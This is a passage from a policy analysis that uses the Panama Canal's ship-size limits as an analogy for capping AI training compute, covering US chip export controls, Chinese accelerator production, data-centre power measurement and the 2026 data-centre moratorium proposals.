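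Schuler (2026) reported in *Panama Canal Raises Daily Transit Capacity as Water Conditions Improve* that by November the lake had recovered enough for the authority to restore the full draft and raise daily bookings from 33 to 34. But that November was the driest on record, and on 2 December the authority announced that it would lower the draft limit again, by a foot, according to Schuler (2026) in *Panama Canal Cuts Draft Limit After Record-Low November Rainfall*.

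A cut in bookings does more damage than a lower draft limit, because ships can meet a lower draft limit by loading less. In August 2026 about half of the gas carriers bound for Asia went round Africa, the highest share in a decade, according to MarineLink's *What El Niño's Return Means for Panama Canal Transits* (2026). A large gas tanker sailing from Houston to Japan takes 45 days by that route instead of 26. Some owners paid more than a million dollars at auction for a place in the canal.

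In 2006 the authority said that the water-saving basins would remove any need for new dams or flooding communities. It now wants to build a $1.6 billion reservoir on the Río Indio, which it says would secure water for the canal and for more than half of Panama's people for the next 50 years. Environmental activists oppose the reservoir, and some argue that an existing lake could supply the water instead.

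Drought can severely reduce traffic, but it does little to limit the size of ships, because ships last for decades and nobody would design one around the lake's depth in a single dry month. A temporary shortage of chips or electricity would probably have a similar effect on AI developers, delaying their training runs without changing the planned size.

### An owner with a reason to raise the limit

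A single authority owns the only canal across Panama, publishes the size limits and decides which ships may pass. This made the limits easy both to enforce and to loosen. When the authority accepted wider ships in 2018, it did not first have to persuade a foreign government or the owner of a rival canal.

The authority also earns more when larger ships come. Under American management the canal was a not-for-profit utility, and the plans for larger locks or a sea-level channel all failed. Panama began to run it as a business after the handover, and voters approved larger locks within seven years. But by 2006 container trade had grown enormously and the old locks were nearly full, so an American administration might have made the same decision without the profit motive. Either way, nobody in charge of the canal ever treated small ships as a goal. The limit lasted because removing it was expensive,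 and the authority relaxed it wherever that was cheap and safe.

A government that wanted to cap AI training would have to keep the limit in place even when raising it became easy. It could hardly rely on companies that sell chips, electricity or data-centre space to do this, since they gain from larger training runs just as the canal authority gains from larger ships. A legal threshold in FLOP resembles the canal's rule on beam, because officials can change it without building anything. Chip factories and power supplies are more like the lock walls, because they can take years to build. The small group of companies that make the most advanced chips is the nearest equivalent to the canal's single owner.

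## Restricting accelerators where they are made and sold

The production of AI accelerators depends on companies in several countries that do work very few others can do. Since 2022 the US government has used this dependence to limit how much computing power Chinese companies can get. It has enforced these limits for four years, longer than any other attempt to restrict AI through its hardware has lasted.

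### From lithography machine to server

Chip factories use light to print circuits onto silicon discs called wafers. TSMC, which still makes nearly all the world's AI chips, prints the finest circuits with ASML's extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines. The logic die, the piece of silicon that does the arithmetic, can be at most about 29 millimetres square.

Accelerators use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), made by stacking memory dies, to supply data to the logic die quickly enough. IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made* shows an H100 with its logic die in the middle and six HBM stacks around it, five of which are active in most versions. In a step called packaging, TSMC mounts the logic die and the memory on a slab of silicon with thousands of tiny wires that connect them. Other companies then build the finished chips into servers.

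The times in this table are rough industry norms, and individual projects vary a good deal.

| Step | Firms that matter most | Home country | Time to add capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography machines | ASML | Netherlands | a year or more from order to delivery |
| Fabrication of logic dies | TSMC | Taiwan | two to four years for a new factory |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States | one to three years |
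| Packaging | TSMC | Taiwan | one to two years |
| Design | Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD | United States | two to three years for a new chip |
| Server assembly | about ten, including Foxconn and Quanta | mostly Taiwan | months |

In the short run, memory and packaging limit output more than logic die production does. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90 per cent of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and of its most advanced packaging capacity, by value, but only about 12 per cent of its advanced logic production. Most of the remaining logic production went into phones, computers and other products. TSMC could therefore make more AI dies by making fewer phone processors, but there is almost no HBM left to divert from other uses. Packaging is probably the best stage at which to count AI chips, because one company does most of the advanced packaging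 and nearly all the chips on those lines are AI chips.

TSMC has little reason to limit its production of AI chips. They brought in around a third of its revenue by July 2026, according to Morgan (2026) in *AI Chips Drive Around A Third Of TSMC Revenues*.

### How many accelerators exist

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* converts every accelerator into H100-equivalents by dividing its peak speed in an 8-bit format by that of the H100. A Google TPUv7 chip counts as about 2.3. The figures are estimates, and for most of them the top of the likely range is about twice the bottom.

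Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world stock above 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026. In a correction that April, Epoch AI (2026) described 1 million as about 5 per cent of the total, which implies roughly 20 million at the end of 2025. Nvidia alone should add 23 million in 2026. Google's TPUs added about 1 million in the second quarter and 2 million in the third, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. The stock should therefore be close to 50 million by the end of 2026. More than half of it will be less than a year old, so a country that loses access to new chips falls behind quickly even if it keeps the ones it has.

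Ownership is concentrated too. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 per cent of the stock at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count. Since 2022, 72 per cent of new AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, including the chips China makes itself.

### A limit on each chip, and chips made to fit it

The US government can control chips made in Taiwan because its export rules cover goods that foreign factories produce with American technology, and every advanced chip factory relies on some of that technology.

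To account for different number formats, the rules multiply a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number. The result is now called total processing performance (TPP). The H100 performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800 (989 × 16). Its TPP is the same in an 8-bit format, because it runs twice as fast but each number has half as many bits.

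The first rule, in October 2022, required a licence to sell China any chip that scored at least 4,800 for processing speed and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia's A100, its leading chip until that year, scored 4,992 and exchanged data at exactly 600, so officials had evidently set the limit with it in mind. But a chip needed a licence only if it reached both figures, whereas the canal turns away a ship that is either too long or too wide. Nvidia therefore had to lower only one figure. It sold China the A800, an A100 with its links slowed to 400 gigabytes per second, and then the H800, an H100 with the same change. The H800 had more than three times the processing speed named in the rule.

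The Commerce Department closed this gap in October 2023. It dropped the link-speed test, so a score of 4,800 was enough to require a licence. It also added a test of performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the logic die, to stop designers from splitting a fast chip into several small ones. Nvidia responded with the H20.

| Chip | TPP | Link speed (GB/s) | Under the 2022 rule | Under the 2023 rule |
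|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | licence needed | licence needed |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | free to sell | licence needed |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | licence needed | licence needed |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | free to sell | licence needed |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | free to sell | free to sell until April 2025 |

The 2023 rule also had a lower tier, for which sellers had to notify the government in advance. For a chip of the H20's density, that tier began at a TPP of 2,400, and the H20 fell 1.3 per cent below that threshold. By comparison, a ship of the maximum beam leaves 3.6 per cent of the width of the original Panama Canal locks unused.

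Nvidia also improved the specifications that the rule did not limit, just as shipowners made Panamax ships longer and stacked containers higher. The H20 does arithmetic at only 15 per cent of the H100's speed, but it has more memory and reads from it faster. That suits it to answering users' questions, because a chip generating text spends much of its time reading the model's parameters from memory. It is poorly suited to training, because a developer would need nearly seven H20s to replace each H100, or about 195,000 of them to complete 10^26 FLOP in 100 days at 40 per cent of peak speed.

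Buyers achieved more with the H800. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported in December 2024 that it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 of them in under two months. V3 uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its training compute was roughly

6 × 37 × 10^9 × 14.8 × 10^12 ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

V3 did about as well as OpenAI's GPT-4o on many tests. To cope with the slow links between chips, DeepSeek's engineers wrote software that sent data while the chips were still calculating. The rule made their work harder but did not limit the size of the training run, because a company could buy as many H800s as it could afford.

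Chips designed to fit a rule lose their market when the rule changes, much as Panamax container ships lost value when the larger locks opened. The A800 and H800 had been on sale for less than a year when the 2023 rule stopped their sale in China. In April 2025 the government required licences for the H20 too, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and purchase commitments. It sold no H20s in China in the following quarter, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*. Shipowners had more notice, since they knew about the new locks more than eight years before they opened. The canal authority was also happy for ships to fill the lock chamber, while American officials treated a chip just under the limit as a loophole.

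### The rules in late 2026

The United States then loosened its restrictions on sales to China. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200 in return for a quarter of the revenue. The H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory, and its TPP is more than three times the 2023 limit. Tom's Hardware reports that several months passed before Chinese companies could order it, and then only for specific institutions and uses. Exporters must also show that the sales will not reduce the chip capacity available to American customers, according to Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation*.

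These conditions matter because H200 exports could undo much of the limit. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, calculated that exporting 3 million H200s in 2026 would give China an amount of AI computing power that it could not produce at home until at least 2028 or 2029. The revenue share also gives the American government a financial interest in selling the chips, just as the canal authority has a financial interest in larger ships.

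The newest rule took effect on 19 November 2026 and sets a threshold for data centres rather than individual chips. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, exporters now need a licence for chips they know will go into any data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides more than 12,000,000 TPP of capacity to companies headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo. That is about 760 H100s, and sites networked to work as one count together.

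Running at 40 per cent of their peak speed, 760 H100s would take about four months to complete a training run the size of DeepSeek-V3's. The threshold covers the total capacity that such companies can use at one data centre, so it comes closer to limiting the training run than the earlier rules did. But it does not limit how long a run may last or how much capacity American companies may use.

The same rule requires licences for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where officials saw a risk that buyers would pass chips on to China. Sales to companies headquartered in the United States are exempt. Chip factories already had to presume that an advanced logic chip from an unapproved designer was a controlled data-centre chip, and they now have fewer ways to show otherwise. The government also formally withdrew most of the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would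 have set up a worldwide licensing system. The Trump administration had announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce that rule.

More changes are likely. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, describes a choice between making deals with China over technology and enforcing the controls robustly, and predicts an outcome between the two.

### China's own chips

Huawei, China's largest designer of AI chips, relies mainly on the Chinese manufacturer SMIC for its logic dies. SMIC cannot buy EUV machines, so it prints its finest circuits by exposing the same layer several times with older equipment. It fits about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC does for Nvidia's newest chips. Epoch AI does not expect China to have its own EUV machines until after 2030.

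A less mature factory also wastes more silicon, especially on large dies. If defects fall randomly on a wafer, the share of dies without any is

share without defects = e^(−area × defects per unit of area)

With 0.2 defects per square centimetre (a figure chosen only for illustration), 26 per cent of 665-square-millimetre dies would be free of defects, compared with 45 per cent of 400-square-millimetre dies. Huawei shrank its dies by this amount between the Ascend 910C, its leading chip of 2025, and its successor, the Ascend 950. Epoch AI thinks this was probably because many of the older dies had come from TSMC, while the new ones come mostly from SMIC.

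Memory is an even tighter limit for now. Chinese firms stockpiled more than 10 million foreign stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) before American controls on it took effect in December 2024, but those stacks are likely to run out in 2026. China's main memory maker, CXMT, has only just begun to mass-produce HBM. Huawei has therefore fitted half of this year's chips with slower memory, the kind used in phones, and designed them for the stage of answering a question that depends least on memory speed.

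Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025, while Nvidia's output rises from 4.5 million to 5.9 million. The gap in computing power is much wider, at 880,000 H100-equivalents for Huawei and 23 million for Nvidia. By that measure, Huawei's output is less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's, and at most about 6 per cent if the uncertain inputs all favour Huawei. According to Tom's Hardware, all Chinese makers together delivered 1.65 million AI chips in 2025, and Nvidia's share of the Chinese market fell below 60 per cent.

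Tom's Hardware estimates that the chips are five to ten years behind Nvidia's and AMD's, while Epoch AI estimates three to four years. Huawei tries to make up for weak chips by connecting more of them. A system due at the end of 2026 links 8,192 chips, compared with 72 in one of Nvidia's current racks, but chips at opposite ends of Huawei's system have to share slower connections.

### Whether the controls speed up Chinese production

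Critics argue that the controls give Huawei and its suppliers a protected home market. A Huawei executive said in 2025 that Chinese chip firms had largely overcome the American curbs. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips already run popular models and are beginning to power training runs, and suggests that the centre of AI development could shift towards China. In Epoch AI's account of how this might happen, developers short of Nvidia chips use Huawei's more, find faults in its software and help to fix them, which makes the next developer more willing to switch.

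Anthropic's *2028* (2026) takes the opposite view. Anthropic has an interest in the answer because it competes with Chinese developers and wants stricter controls, but its point about timing is fair. China launched its main chip-independence programmes years before the 2022 rule, and despite heavy spending its chipmakers still cannot produce leading chips or HBM at scale.

Both sides can be partly right. The US ban on selling chips raises demand for Chinese ones, but the US ban on selling lithography machines and memory makes it hard for Chinese factories to meet that demand. Without the ban on machines and memory, the chip ban might well have backfired.

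Epoch AI's projections suggest that the combination could still limit Huawei in 2028. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese HBM alone, it would make about 1 million H100-equivalents a year by then, around 1 per cent of Nvidia's output. Huawei's access to memory should improve greatly, with Nvidia's advantage in usable HBM falling from 73 times in 2026 to 11 times in 2028. But Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory should rise from 2.7 times to 9 times over the same period. Multiplying the two gives a total gap of about 200 times in 2026 and 100 times in 2028.

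Under optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory production, Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, between half and four-fifths of what Nvidia is making in 2026. On these numbers, the controls and Nvidia's existing lead would keep Huawei, China's largest chip designer, more than four years behind Nvidia in total output. Four years is a long time in AI, but Chinese output would still be growing fast in 2030.

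### Whether Chinese training runs became smaller

China has far less AI computing power than the United States. Anthropic cites executives at leading Chinese AI companies who call compute a chief constraint and blame export controls. DeepSeek tried to train a later model, R2, on Huawei's chips, but could not complete a training run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI called the software for Chinese chips bug-prone and poorly documented, and expected Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training for at least a few years.

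There is less evidence about the size of the runs themselves. DeepSeek-V3 took about a twelfth of the compute of Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in the same year. But DeepSeek used its 2,048 chips for less than two months. It could have trained with more than three times as much compute by running the same chips for six months, so the supply of chips did not set the size of that run. Money is another possible explanation, since Anthropic itself says Chinese companies lack the revenue and capital of their American rivals.

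Chinese developers have also begun to train large models on domestic hardware. Meituan, a delivery company, has reported training a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese accelerators. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines this report. If each chip were half as fast as an H100, the cluster could complete 10^26 FLOP in about four months, running at 40 per cent of its peak speed.

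The controls have very probably reduced the total amount of AI work that Chinese companies can do, including experiments and serving customers. They have probably also made the largest Chinese training runs smaller, but nobody can say by how much without knowing what these companies would have spent on chips if sales were unrestricted.

### How many chips one run can use

Restricting supply limits how many chips a country or company holds, but the owner still decides how many of them to use in one training run. A single run can use far fewer chips than the owner holds.

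The largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, would take some 146,000 H100s running for 100 days at 40 per cent of peak. China held around 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, about a third of them smuggled, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). A run of that size would occupy about 7 per cent of that total. The chips belong to many owners who use them for other things, but a government determined to match the largest known run could gather enough of them.

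Even a single Chinese site is large enough for a very large training run. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has computing power equal to 81,000 H100s, all from Ascend chips. The site has only 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, but in 100 days at 40 per cent of peak it could complete about 2.8 × 10^26 FLOP. At 20 per cent, to allow for Huawei's weaker software, it could complete about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP.

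Limiting chip supply would be an even less precise way to enforce a worldwide cap. To keep every company's training runs below 10^26 FLOP by limiting chips alone, governments would have to hold each company to about 8,000 H100-equivalents, assuming a run can last a year. The five largest American owners had about 14 million in total at the end of 2025. Such a cut would stop large training runs, but it would also take away almost all the chips these companies use to serve customers.

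Freezing the stock of accelerators would be less drastic, but it would take years to have much effect on the largest runs. With a world stock of 50 million, a company with a tenth of it could complete about 1.7 × 10^28 FLOP in 100 days. That is 34 times the largest known run, or about two years of growth at the recent rate of fivefold a year. Some companies may already have used part of this room for growth in undisclosed runs.

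### The five questions applied to chip supply

1. Must everyone pass this point? Nearly everyone who wants the best accelerators depends on ASML, TSMC and three memory makers. China has built a second route, which is slower and more expensive, like the voyage round South America. Chinese companies can also smuggle chips or rent them abroad.

2. Does the object itself stop what is too large? Mostly officials have to do it, by refusing licences and catching violations. The nearest thing to a lock wall is China's lack of EUV machines and HBM, since no inspector has to watch SMIC to keep it from printing circuits that its equipment cannot print. Even this depends on the Dutch and American governments continuing to block the sale of the machines.

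3. Can size be measured from outside? A chip's speed is easy to look up, and governments could count chips accurately at the packaging stage if TSMC let them in. After the sale it becomes much harder to know who has the chips, and neither a chip's data sheet nor a sales record tells an official how many chips are working on the same model.

4. How slow and costly is it to raise the limit? The rules can change almost overnight. The government restricted the H20 in April 2025 and had partly reversed course before the end of the year. The physical limit is far slower to move. A new chip factory takes years to build, and Chinese engineers are unlikely to have a working substitute for ASML's machines this decade.

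5. Can the thing be divided and passed through in parts? Yes, and this is the main weakness of a limit on individual chips. The A800, the H800 and the H20 all complied with the rules when Nvidia put them on sale, and a buyer with enough money could make up for slower chips by connecting more of them. The data-centre threshold of November 2026 deals with this by adding up the chips that work together, but only for customers from China and other embargoed countries.

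## Power connections and limits on the size of a data centre

Unlike accelerators, which can move between owners and countries, a large data centre stays in one place, and it needs so much electricity that the local utility has to know about it. A limit on a site's power or size would apply to every chip there, regardless of who made it or how it arrived. American politicians proposed several such limits in 2026, mostly because voters were angry about electricity bills.

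### How a site gets its power

A developer applies to the local utility for a connection of a given size in megawatts (MW). Engineers at the utility or the regional grid operator study whether existing lines and power stations can meet the extra demand, and what new infrastructure it would require. Once the parties agree on who pays, the utility runs a line to a substation at the site, where transformers lower the voltage to a level the buildings can use.

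New York's grid operator keeps a queue of these requests. In May 2026 it held nearly 12,000 MW from data centres, more than 8,000 MW of which had arrived in 2025, according to Linklaters' *New York becomes first U.S. state*. PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 eastern and midwestern states, has no such queue. It relies on local utilities to report the large projects they expect, then judges how many will appear (PJM, 2026). Not all of them will, and GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026) describes "phantom data centers", whose developers ask for power without firm plans to build.

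PJM's studies are on course to take two years. On 16 November 2026, PJM (2026) proposed to cut this to one year by studying new power stations and large consumers together and demanding financial commitments earlier. It asked for a federal decision within 120 days, by mid-March 2027. Any new lines and substations are built after the study, which lengthens the wait.

Developers who need power quickly can generate it on site, usually with gas turbines. OpenAI's Stargate site at Abilene, Texas, has both turbines and substations. Sites that start with on-site generation almost always get a grid connection later, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, a guide to how the institute studies data centres.

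### Federal rules for large consumers

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates the transmission of electricity between states. In October 2025 the Energy Secretary, Chris Wright, directed it to write a national rule to speed up connections for consumers of 20 MW or more. Instead, on 18 June 2026, FERC took the looser approach of ordering each of the six regional grid operators it regulates to justify its rules for large consumers or propose better ones. The operators had to cover five subjects, including faster studies, fair sharing of costs, and sites with their own generators.

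The orders changed no rules by themselves, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner's summary, *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection*. They let each region decide what counts as a large consumer, and FERC left the proposal for a national rule open. The major grid operators filed their plans on 16 November, according to Howland's *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* (2026). One operator in the central United States already offers large consumers a service for up to seven years, provided it can interrupt their supply. This lets a site connect before the grid can guarantee it power at all times.

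None of these rules caps the size of a connection. FERC presents its orders as a way to deliver power sooner and help the country lead in AI. FERC also has less control over connections than the canal authority has over ships. In October it rejected most of a PJM plan to cut supply to large consumers that do not bring matching new generation. Howland (2026), in *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*, reports that FERC thought the plan intruded on states' powers and appeared discriminatory.

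### The largest sites

Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks sites by IT power, the electricity their computing equipment can draw. Cooling and other losses typically add 20 to 40 per cent to that.

| Rank | Operating in November 2026 | Largest when complete |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | New Carlisle (Amazon, for Anthropic), 1,037 MW | Fairwater Wisconsin (Microsoft), 2,263 MW in 2028 |
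| 2 | Colossus 2 (SpaceX), 946 MW | New Carlisle, 1,925 MW in 2028 |
| 3 | Stargate Abilene (Oracle, for OpenAI), 824 MW | Stargate New Mexico (Oracle, for OpenAI), 1,750 MW in 2028 |

For comparison, the city of San Diego uses about 800 MW on average. PJM complains that power stations and transmission lines are not being added fast enough to keep up with demand. Yet according to Epoch AI, the computing power of the largest AI site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, from about 100,000 H100-equivalents that September to about a million now. Waiting for power may have delayed many projects, but it has not yet stopped the largest site from growing.

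The ranking depends on what counts as one site. Epoch AI groups buildings that share an owner or operator and are usually less than 10 kilometres apart, whether or not a network connects them. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* describes another ranking in which Google takes the top two places, because the analysts count several of its campuses around Omaha as one site and several around Columbus as another. A law that caps the size of a site also has to define what counts as one.

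### What outsiders can see

To find AI data centres in satellite images, Epoch AI looks for cooling units with large fans, rows of backup generators and a substation. It can then estimate a site's power from its cooling plant, because nearly all the electricity that goes into a chip comes out as heat:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from other equipment, such as power supplies and lights. At a Google site in Omaha, the analysts counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. Calculating the capacity from the cooling-water flow given in a permit produces 211.7 MW.

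Power is harder to estimate at other sites. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the analysts first mistook one type of cooling equipment for another and got an unrealistic estimate of 1,500 MW. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious cooling equipment when seen from above, though a single building can house tens of thousands of chips. Epoch AI reckons that 80 per cent of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

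Permits are useful because they are often available before a data centre is built. Developers normally need an air-quality permit for diesel generators or gas turbines, and many local governments publish these permits online, sometimes with blueprints. Officials could learn more by asking the utility, whose meter records how much electricity a site takes from the grid.

Even with this evidence, Epoch AI often cannot tell who is using a site or how much of it they use, because cloud companies and AI developers keep many of their contracts secret.

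### From megawatts to operations

A limit in megawatts restricts training by limiting how many chips a site can run:

number of chips = site power ÷ power per chip

An H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, counting its share of the servers and other computing equipment. A site with 20 MW can therefore run about 14,300 of them. At 40 per cent of peak for 100 days, they would complete

14,300 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10^6 ≈ 4.9 × 10^25 FLOP

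That is slightly more than Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. Newer chips do more computation with the same power. Abilene has the computing power of about a million H100s and draws 824 MW, or 0.82 kW per H100-equivalent. Meta's planned Hyperion site in Louisiana should provide 3.7 million H100-equivalents from 1,632 MW in 2028, or 0.44 kW each.

| Chips | Power per H100-equivalent | 20 MW for 100 days | 50 MW for 100 days |
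|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1.4 kW | 4.9 × 10^25 FLOP | 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP |
| Those at Abilene, 2026 | 0.82 kW | 8.3 × 10^25 FLOP | 2.1 × 10^26 FLOP |
| Those planned for Hyperion, 2028 | 0.44 kW | 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP | 3.9 × 10^26 FLOP |

The last two rows rest on Epoch AI's estimates. The Hyperion row may be too high for a run in a 16-bit format, because H100-equivalents compare speeds in an 8-bit format. The trend is still clear. To hold a site to 4.9 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, a government that started with a 20 MW limit would have to lower it to about 12 MW for Abilene's chips and about 6 MW for Hyperion's.

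Developers can get more computation from the same power in other ways too. Epoch AI believes most frontier training runs now use 8-bit numbers. Using them would double the figures in the table if the chips reached the same share of their peak speed. Running for a year instead of 100 days would multiply the figures by 3.65. With both changes, a 20 MW site with chips like Abilene's could complete about 6 × 10^26 FLOP, more than the largest known training run. If the limit also included electricity for cooling, the total would be 17 to 29 per cent lower.

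The largest sites are far bigger than any known run requires. A run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP at Abilene would use about 120 MW, or 15 per cent of the site's power, for 100 days. The whole site could perform about 3.4 × 10^27 FLOP in that time.

### How the Sanders bill defines a site

Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* in March 2026. It would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centres until Congress passes a list of other laws. Its definition of an AI data centre has three parts, and a facility must meet all of them:

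1. The buildings and equipment stand on a single site, or on sites that are contiguous, adjacent or "otherwise connected".

2. The same entity, or entities under common control, own or operate them.

3. Either somebody uses them to develop or operate AI models "at scale", or they have more than 20 MW of power and are built for dense computing. Dense means that they can deliver at least 20 kilowatts to one rack (a cabinet of servers) or can cool their hardware with liquid.

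The bill does not define "at scale", so officials would have to decide whether a 10-megawatt building full of AI chips counts, and companies would challenge their decisions in court. The power and density test is much easier to check, because an inspector can read a transformer's rating or look for cooling pipes. It would cover almost any new site for frontier training, since a current Nvidia rack of 72 chips draws more than 100 kilowatts. Developers could stay below 20 kilowatts per rack by installing only one eight-chip H100 server in each, which draws about 11 kilowatts, but they would need more space and longer cables.

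The physical test also covers sites that have nothing to do with frontier AI. Nat Purser, who works on AI policy at the advocacy group Public Knowledge, points out in Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy* that ordinary cloud and corporate data centres can have the same features, and puts AI at about a quarter of all data-centre work in 2025. The overlap is hard to avoid because buildings can change purpose. Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio began as a conventional data centre in 2017, and Meta turned it into one of the world's largest AI sites from 2025. Under the bill, a company that installed new AI racks in an old building would probably be upgrading it. But the ban would not apply if the company moved its existing chips from other work to training, because it would not have built or upgraded anything.

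"Otherwise connected" could matter more than any other phrase in the definition, and a court could reasonably read it in two ways. If it covers only roads, pipes and power lines, a developer could put buildings a few kilometres apart and treat each as a separate site. If it also covers network links, Google's campuses around Omaha might be one data centre, and so might almost any group of buildings with the same owner, since nearly all data centres have links to others.

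The rule on common control prevents a company from dividing a site among its own subsidiaries. It works less well where unrelated companies own neighbouring parts. At Abilene, Oracle owns the chips that OpenAI uses, and Microsoft is to own the chips in an expansion. The two parts would count as one data centre if a single company operated both, and possibly as two if not. The definition does not add up the capacity that one AI developer rents from several owners.

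### What the bill would do

Because the ban covers only building and upgrading, existing sites could keep running at full power. Abilene alone could complete a training run about seven times as large as the largest known one. Companies that already have such sites would gain an advantage over those without them. The canal authority made a similar exception for wide ships it had approved before 1981, but those ships did not set the limit for everyone else.

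The ban on upgrading could also restrict a switch to more efficient chips, which a limit in megawatts alone would not. The definition covers equipment such as server racks, so replacing old racks with faster ones would probably count as an upgrade. The Energy Department could check compliance through inspections and subpoenas, and it would publish a quarterly report on every AI data centre. These reports would have to include information on energy, water, noise and wages, but not on the number of chips or their training runs.

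The export clause goes much further than existing chip controls. It would ban exports of computing hardware for AI data centres, or for large-scale AI work, to any country without laws comparable to those the bill calls for Congress to pass. These include laws on electricity prices, union jobs and the sharing of AI profits. Probably no country has all of them, so the ban would cover practically the whole world when the bill took effect.

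Building could resume once Congress had passed the required laws and expressly ended the moratorium. One of the laws would require the federal government to review AI products for safety before release, but a company could still train a dangerous model and use it internally. None of the laws would limit the size of a training run. The bill is therefore better seen as pressure on Congress to regulate AI than as a lasting cap.

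### New York's pause

New York adopted the first statewide pause on 14 July 2026. Governor Kathy Hochul's executive order stopped the state's environmental agency from issuing certain permits for data centres that "consume or can consume" 50 MW or more. Including "can consume" is sensible, because it prevents an owner from avoiding the pause by promising to run a large site at low power. The pause lasts until the state finishes a study of the industry's effects on the grid, water, air and local communities. Hochul expects this to take about a year, but the order sets no deadline, according to Foley & Lardner's *New York just pressed pause on large data center permitting* (2026).

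The order covers new sites and expansions, but not projects whose permit applications were already complete. It does not affect local permits, and it exempts sites used mainly for manufacturing, medicine, education or research, as MeriTalk's *New York pauses new hyperscale data centers for up to one year* reports. Sites already running are also unaffected. One of them, Lake Mariner, which Anthropic uses, was due to reach the equivalent of 270,000 H100s by the end of October.

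The state legislature had passed its own one-year pause with a threshold of 20 MW, which the Rockland County Business Journal expected the governor to veto. The difference in thresholds matters for the company DataBank, which wants to expand a site in Orangeburg. The site falls below 50 MW, so the governor's order does not stop the expansion. With chips like those at Abilene, a site just below 50 MW could perform about 2 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days, twice the level at which the 2023 executive order required developers to report a training run.

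Maine nearly became the first state to impose a pause on data centres. Its legislature voted for one in April, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it. The Regulatory Review's *Jockeying for Control of AI Data Centers* says her only objection was that it made no exception for one data centre that had already been approved. *‘I wouldn't call it panic’* (Long and Webb, 2026) reports that by July lawmakers in 15 states had introduced moratorium bills, and dozens of towns and counties had passed moratoriums of their own.

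### The calls for a national pause in November 2026

Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a Democrat from New York, introduced the House version of the Sanders bill, H.R. 9442, on 24 June. It has 15 sponsors, all Democrats, and is still in committee, according to LegiScan's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). Siegel and Portuondo (2026) reported in *Data center moratorium still has few takers on Capitol Hill* that in July the House energy committee was preparing to vote on other data-centre bills, none of them a moratorium.

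The midterm elections improved the chances of a data-centre moratorium. Democrats won both chambers of Congress, and voters in ten states decided 41 ballot measures on data centres. They supported some form of restriction in all but one, according to Edwards (2026), in *How Democrats could unleash sweeping data center crackdown*. The following week Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, urged his party to act before it lost its Senate majority, and a moratorium was among his proposals. On 17 November a group of current and newly elected House Democrats called for the Sanders bill to pass.

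No national moratorium had become law by early December. Unpassed bills lapse when the new Congress meets in January, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce theirs. An analyst at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Edwards that somebody will probably do so, but that it is hard to predict how much support the bill would have. President Trump, whose administration wants more data centres, could also veto it. Critics of data centres disagree about a ban. Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026) quotes an economist, Matt Hasan, who warns that a coalition demanding accountability from the industry is not necessarily ready to halt construction.

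### Electricity bills, the environment and AI safety

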